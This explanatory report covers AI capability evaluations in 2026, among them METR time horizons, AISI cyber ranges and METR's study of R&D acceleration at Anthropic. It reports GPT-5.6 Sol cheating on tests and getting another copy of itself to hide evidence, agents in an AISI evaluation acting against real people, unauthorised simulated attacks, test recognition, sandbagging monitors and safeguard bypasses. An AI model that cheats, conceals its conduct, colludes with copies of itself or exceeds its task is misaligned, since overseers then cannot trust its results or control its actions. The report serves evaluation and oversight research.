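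In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The added tasks narrowed the ranges of the estimates for recent models. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The revised series showed the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a month of progress at that doubling rate, so the correction mattered little for the trend.

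The range around each new value matters much more. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein, a METR researcher, warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR's estimates rose from three hours for GPT-5 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6 in six months, which is one doubling every three months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the doubling time was about eight months, slower than the original trend. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was about six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

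METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR considers higher values unreliable with the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Around the same time, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might not be able to create similar new tasks fast enough to keep measuring through the end of the year.

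Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If METR wanted thirty new tasks of 40 hours each and had three people do every one, it would have to pay for 3,600 hours of skilled work, nearly two years for one person. If the time horizon doubles every few months, the new tasks could be too easy for the models before the timing is finished.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026 METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in its tests. Cheating here means raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in its usual set-up, and Sol's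 measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours on the standard method. That puts it about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress even at the fastest recent pace.

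Each treatment is defensible, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. Counting cheats as failures probably underestimates what the model can do when it can't cheat. Excluding those attempts seems fairer, but it discards Sol's attempts at several of the most informative long tasks and raises the upper end of the interval to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different horizon from the same model.

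### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published a new evaluation with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of seven months. Some press accounts instead cite a doubling every four months on METR's original chart, which makes the pace look almost unchanged.

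Over two years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about 100. If the time horizon is one 40-hour week in November 2026, two years later it would be about eleven weeks at the slower pace and about two working years at the faster one. It would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in early 2030 at the slower pace and in mid-2028 at the faster one.

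The new pace relies more than the old one on estimates of how long tasks take people, because METR mostly estimated the times for the new tasks instead of measuring them. If it overestimated every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every value by a constant doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic scale. But if METR overestimated mainly the longest tasks, it would exaggerate the newest models' progress. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If overestimates accounted for one of those doublings, the true doubling time would be a little over five months.

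METR also gave models two kinds of work that depend on judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Press accounts of these designs differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Faisal also says that none was good enough for METR to use, but he quotes METR's grade for Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

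These statements are compatible if a design could reach METR's bar and still not be worth using. The grades are more informative than the verdict that the designs were useless, because they show which way the models' performance is changing, though not how fast. METR had few tasks of this kind, and a change from one verbal grade to another isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

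One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score code or a mathematical answer immediately, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to check may not have improved as quickly. METR's main series consists largely of checkable tasks, so it mostly measures the kind of work on which models have probably advanced most.

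### What happens on real work

METR has always acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the list of differences in the 2025 paper. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The tasks involve no other agents to compete or cooperate with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people from its own circles. He considers the results almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity.

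If the people timed on METR's tasks were unrepresentative, every horizon could be too long or too short, but that alone would not create a steady rise across models. The tasks' lack of realism is a more serious objection, because models may be improving more slowly at messy work than at neat work. Finding out requires measuring models' success on tasks that people actually needed done.

OpenAI has begun to publish such data about its own researchers. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates success rates without help. From March to October, these rose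 from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success varied as much with the kind of work as with its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct.

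*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), makes the most detailed argument that METR's chart misleads. Naam used the data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter raised to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

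Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's figures gives a rough check. The calculation below treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and solves for h and β in each month.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

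The 50% horizon doubled about every five months on these figures, slower than METR's latest pace but faster than its original one. The 80% horizon barely changed. Naam is therefore right that the tasks agents can do reliably are still short, but his choice of 80% makes progress look slower than it would at 50%. The 80% values are also much less certain, because they are far shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks in the data. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes.

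The two horizons can move apart when agents improve a lot at some kinds of work and little at others. Agents can then complete many tasks of several hours but still fail at some short ones, so β falls. In OpenAI's data, it fell from about 0.69 to 0.46. A firm deciding what to delegate would learn more from success rates for each kind of work than from a single horizon.

Part of Naam's gap arises because the two figures he compares are based on different people's working times. METR's times are for generally skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam reports that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A researcher at OpenAI already knows the company's code, so a job that takes METR's testers ten hours might take them one. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, or six or seven months of growth at METR's latest pace. Naam also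 compares real tasks with horizons he extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The latest measured 80% horizon he cites, for Mythos Preview, is four hours, which is about 15 times OpenAI's figure.

The tasks also change from month to month. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates understate progress if researchers now delegate harder jobs of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

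A time horizon can also understate what agents can do on some work. The METR researcher who doubted that new tasks could keep up pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. These jobs had very precise specifications, and an agent could keep testing its work against them. A 20-minute real-world task with vague instructions may be harder for an agent than a month-long task with a complete set of tests.

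### Which risks the horizon is meant to signal

METR uses the horizon mainly to judge two dangers. In AI R&D automation, AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and progress could become too fast for people to control. In rogue replication, an agent copies itself to computers outside its owner's control and keeps running there. Both would require long chains of actions without human help, so a short horizon is evidence against them. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement, partly because the estimate was on trend and partly because OpenAI had made no critical changes to the model's design or training.

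This reasoning needs an upper limit on what the model can do. A range that ends at 350 minutes makes it hard to believe that a model could run a research project alone for months. A result of "at least 16 hours" rules out much less, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the upper limit depended on how METR treated cheating. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The trend is weak support, because an important reason to test a new model is to find out whether it departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

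METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes risk assessments that combine capability tests with extrapolation, evidence from real-world use and information requested from companies. The success rates from OpenAI and Google are valuable for these assessments because automated AI research would first appear at such companies. The evaluation-design task is also relevant, since a system that cannot tell useful experiments from useless ones would still need people to direct it, however long it could work.

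Many other harms don't require long tasks. Writing a convincing scam message takes a person minutes, so models could already do it when their horizons were under an hour, and a longer horizon adds little to that danger. Software tasks also show almost nothing about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, treats people unfairly or encourages unhealthy dependence. Hacking is more like METR's tasks, but an average over general programming work cannot show whether models are improving faster at attacking systems than at building them.

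The time horizon also doesn't measure how a model will use its abilities. METR learned from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI shared that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour and had tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, but said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. None of this behaviour raises a model's time horizon. Under the standard scoring, each detected cheat counts as a failure, so more detected cheating shortens a model's horizon and makes it look less dangerous.

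## Cyber capability: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

Unlike METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking separately from other software work. The British government set it up in 2023. AISI has tested successive generations of frontier models since November 2023, so it can report a trend as well as individual results.

### Access before release

In 2024 AISI said that it focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and that a state body can use national security information to judge their risks. Developers give AISI remote access to a model, sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards. AISI often can't train the model further, so its tests might miss capabilities that a determined attacker could draw out. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the results inform daily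 contact with AI companies and national security partners.

This access is voluntary. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October a newspaper reported that Washington had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he concedes that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and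 Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among the gaps in British regulation.

Losing access to models would also distort the trend. AISI fits its line to the best models of each period, so if the strongest model were missing, progress would seem to slow even if it hadn't. AISI said in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

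### Graded tasks and the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's basic test is a set of self-contained hacking exercises. In each one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by working out how a program functions without its source code or by breaking into a website. AISI rates the difficulty of each exercise by how much experience a person would need to solve it.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks in AISI's 70-task set |
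|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI uses these 70 when it compares new models with old ones.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is its first public analysis of trends and draws on tests of more than 30 models. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

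AISI usually runs each task ten times per model. It calculates the standard error of the average success rate as s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the success rates on them. With 25 tasks and an s of 0.4, the standard error is 8 percentage points. Noise could easily explain a difference of a few points between two models, but a rise of 40 points is far too large to be noise.

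AISI found rapid progress in other fields too. Models beat people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%. When non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet.

Safeguards improved less evenly. AISI found a way around them in every system it tested, but for two models released six months apart, this took an expert 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Two equally capable models can therefore pose very different risks, depending on how much effort their developers put into safeguards, and capability trends alone cannot show that difference.

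### How the doubling time changed

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, using METR's method. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of task that the best models completed with a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and warned readers not to treat its findings as a forecast.

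In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed that AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February. The February estimate uses an 80% success rate. AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%, so the choice of success rate doesn't explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from the choice of period. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* begins in early 2023, whereas the February estimate begins in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

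The revision makes a large difference to any forecast based on the first figure. If the horizon is x₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a level L after

T = d × log2(L / x₀) months.

The table starts from a horizon of one hour in mid-2025.

| Date | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 2.8 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Mid-2027 | 8 hours | 34 hours |
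| Mid-2028 | 23 hours | 202 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of two after one year and nearly nine after three. The slower trend reaches a 40-hour working week around the start of 2029, the faster one in the summer of 2027. Because T is proportional to d, the revision shortens the wait for any level by 41%, counted from mid-2025. A ministry that learned of the revision in February 2026, several months into that wait, would have seen its remaining time before the 40-hour level fall by about half, from about three years to a year and a half.

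AISI checked how much the February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the 40-hour horizon 22 to 27 months after mid-2025. This range does not account for a possible change of pace. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI could not tell whether these two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 completed five, so the tests could not show where either model would begin to fail. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks. That supports the faster pace up to early 2026 but can't show what happened afterwards.

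### A trend that depends on the test budget

AISI obtained these horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The limit keeps results comparable between old and new models, but it also stops attempts that might have succeeded with more tokens. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested larger limits and published the results in *More compute, more capability*.

Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of progress at the February pace. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so it relies on extrapolating the fitted curve.

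The token budget also affects the speed of the trend. For models from the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit would correspond to about 2.9 months at the higher one. According to AISI, this is because longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and because newer models make better use of a larger budget. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On a test of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

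A real attacker is unlikely to stop at 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, 50 million tokens would cost a little over $40, which almost any criminal could afford. The 2.5-million-token limit is useful for comparing generations of models, but the 50-million-token limit better shows what an attacker could do with them.

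### The 32-step network attack

Short exercises don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a long chain of actions. In a range called "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to one point in a corporate network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours.

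In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. A few months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". The table gives AISI's results, including those for the Chinese model Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with CAISI, the US testing centre. The intervals are standard exact intervals for ten attempts.

| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
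|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Under 1% to 45% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models by completion rate alone, but they show that each can finish. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI noted that this version did better than the one it tested earlier, so a pre-release test can become outdated even when no new model is announced.

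Gradual improvement in skill can produce a sudden change from failure to frequent success. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 93% success rate per step to finish one attack in ten, and 98.4% to finish six in ten. Completion rates therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models from August 2024 to February 2026, found that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off.

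The simulation omits much of what protects a real network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists the differences: the network has no active defenders or defensive software, the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately included a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

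Even modest defences could make a large difference. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a 60% completion rate would fall to about 12%. But criminals can look for the weakest of thousands of networks, and a human hacker can help when the agent gets stuck. The completion rate could therefore overstate or understate the chance of success against a real company. In May AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests.

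### How far open-weight models lag

A closed model's developer can block users, monitor requests and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those options, and anyone who downloads a copy can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so defenders have some time to prepare for a dangerous ability before it becomes available without those controls.

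AISI measures the lag by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with that of an earlier closed model that performs about as well. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short hacking tasks. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

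Other estimates are similar. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general lag of four months on a widely used index of benchmarks and up to eight months on METR's tasks, and Epoch AI's measure of hacking skill gives six to seven months. AISI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that these models have more trouble with long tasks. The difference between GLM-5.2's results on short tasks and on networks fits the second explanation, though AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it includes few ranges.

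These lags come from past models, so they may not predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match the April 2026 jump between August and November. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, was still well behind. In the joint test it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. Another test, which is public, used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. As of late November, AISI's blog listed no newer comparison showing whether another open-weight model had caught up.

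Defenders often have less time to prepare than the measured lag suggests, because they can start only when they get access to the closed model or learn what to fix, which may be months after the developer's first tests. Four months is enough to install available software updates and check old accounts, but an organisation that reviews its security once a year could miss the whole period. At the February doubling time, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best freely available model has a time horizon between a third and just over half that of the best closed one.

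Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far as GLM-5.2 or the Opus models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got around the refusals just by trying again.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model tries as hard in a test as it would in real use. Some models can tell the two apart. In April 2026, for example, AISI put an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and also identified one of the human operators.

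A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests, including the models' written reasoning, for signs of this. AISI found no model that reasoned about sandbagging, but a few times, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Models could also sandbag when AISI told them to.

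If the monitor had caught every case, finding none in 2,700 records would make a sandbagging rate above about one in 900 unlikely. But the monitor can't detect an intention that a model doesn't write down. AISI also found that such monitors become less accurate on difficult tasks, because deliberate failure there looks much like an honest mistake. The search is therefore good evidence against frequent sandbagging that 2025 models reasoned about openly, but weak evidence against subtler sandbagging.

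If newer models hid more of their ability than older ones, progress would look slower than it was. A constant bias would not change the doubling time, as with errors in METR's task times. Cheating can instead raise scores. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and METR found it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a model can recognise a test, results about how it chooses to behave are less reliable than results about what it can do. A model that completes a network attack has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But a model that stays within its instructions may do so only because it recognises the test. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is worrying, but a low rate would have been harder to interpret. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence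 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that oversight of AI agents relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Risks that arise before release

Testing a model shortly before release misses the period when its developer is already using it internally. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI wrote that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

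That summer, agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations went outside their task and took action against real people. AISI had given them internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

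Watching for risks during development would require access to unfinished models and to records of how a company uses them. AISI's voluntary agreements give it models before deployment, but the company decides when to hand each one over. AISI says it wants to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them. That practice could later become formal technical standards.

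## AI speeding up AI research: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal records to study how the company develops its models before release. METR wanted to know the company's research acceleration, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the development of further AI. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

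Faster AI research leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. Suppose a company is 18 months of ordinary progress away from a model that can reliably break into hospital networks, and hospitals need 12 months to secure those networks. At the ordinary pace, the hospitals finish six months before the model arrives. If the pace doubles, the model arrives after nine months, three months before the hospitals finish. People who write tests for AI models have the same problem, as METR and AISI found when models became too capable for their longest tasks to measure.

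Acceleration could also compound. If one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation cuts the time for the next by a fifth, five generations take about 40 months instead of 60. But improvements tend to become harder to find, which slows progress. Because of these diminishing returns, METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising unless the company greatly increased what it put into research.

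### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR's main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, estimated from many benchmarks together. One benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The ECI estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

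score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with α = 0.2.

| Model's capability C | Score on benchmark with D = 130 | Score on benchmark with D = 160 |
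|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | Under 1% |
| 145 | 95% | 5% |
| 160 | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 175 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The easier benchmark distinguishes the two weakest models, but comparing the two strongest requires the harder one. Models with informative scores on both benchmarks determine the estimated difference in difficulty between them.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other choices would change the number of points gained per year but not the ratio between two growth rates (e.g. "twice as fast").

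The measured acceleration depends on how the index spaces the benchmarks by difficulty. If the hardest tests are closer in difficulty to the older ones than the index assumes, recent models have gained fewer points than they seem to have, and some of the acceleration disappears. The spacing is most uncertain at the top of the scale, where few models have managed the hardest tests at all.

### Detecting a change of slope

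If capability grows by b points a year until a date t₀ and by b + c points a year afterwards, the trend is

C(t) = a + b·t before t₀, and C(t) = a + b·t + c·(t − t₀) after it.

The acceleration is (b + c)/b. A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst can choose where to bend it and by how much. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

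In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI instead tested how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, predicted later data. A hyperbola rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted the curves to the early part of each series, compared their predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping a single observation would change which curve predicted best, and whether more frequent releases were making progress look faster.

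Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

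The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

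*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. The material included benchmark scores of internal models, training compute, the efficiency of training methods over time, headcount, how much code staff produced, spending on AI agents, and records of research AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic declined a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

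Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring research acceleration met with METR often and helped with the analysis. Their help probably kept METR from misreading unfamiliar data, but it also meant that METR learned about the evidence partly from employees of the company it was assessing. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

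Those models greatly affected the result. METR had data on three recent ones, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR dated internal models by the day most employees could use them, to place them on the same timeline as public releases. A series based only on public releases would have ended one or more models earlier. METR's November tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, cover only public models.

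METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before.

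The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from benchmark spacing. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference between this and 1.9. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and 1.4 may be too low. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

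METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The range of 1.3 to 3 is easier to defend than the estimate of 1.9 because it allows for errors that the confidence interval leaves out.

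### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The twofold figure does not by itself measure how much AI sped up research, because a company can also speed up for other reasons. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October, perhaps 80%, but thought that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

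If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the same 80% share, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times the old rate if the overall acceleration were 1.3 times, and to 2.6 times if it were 3 times. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

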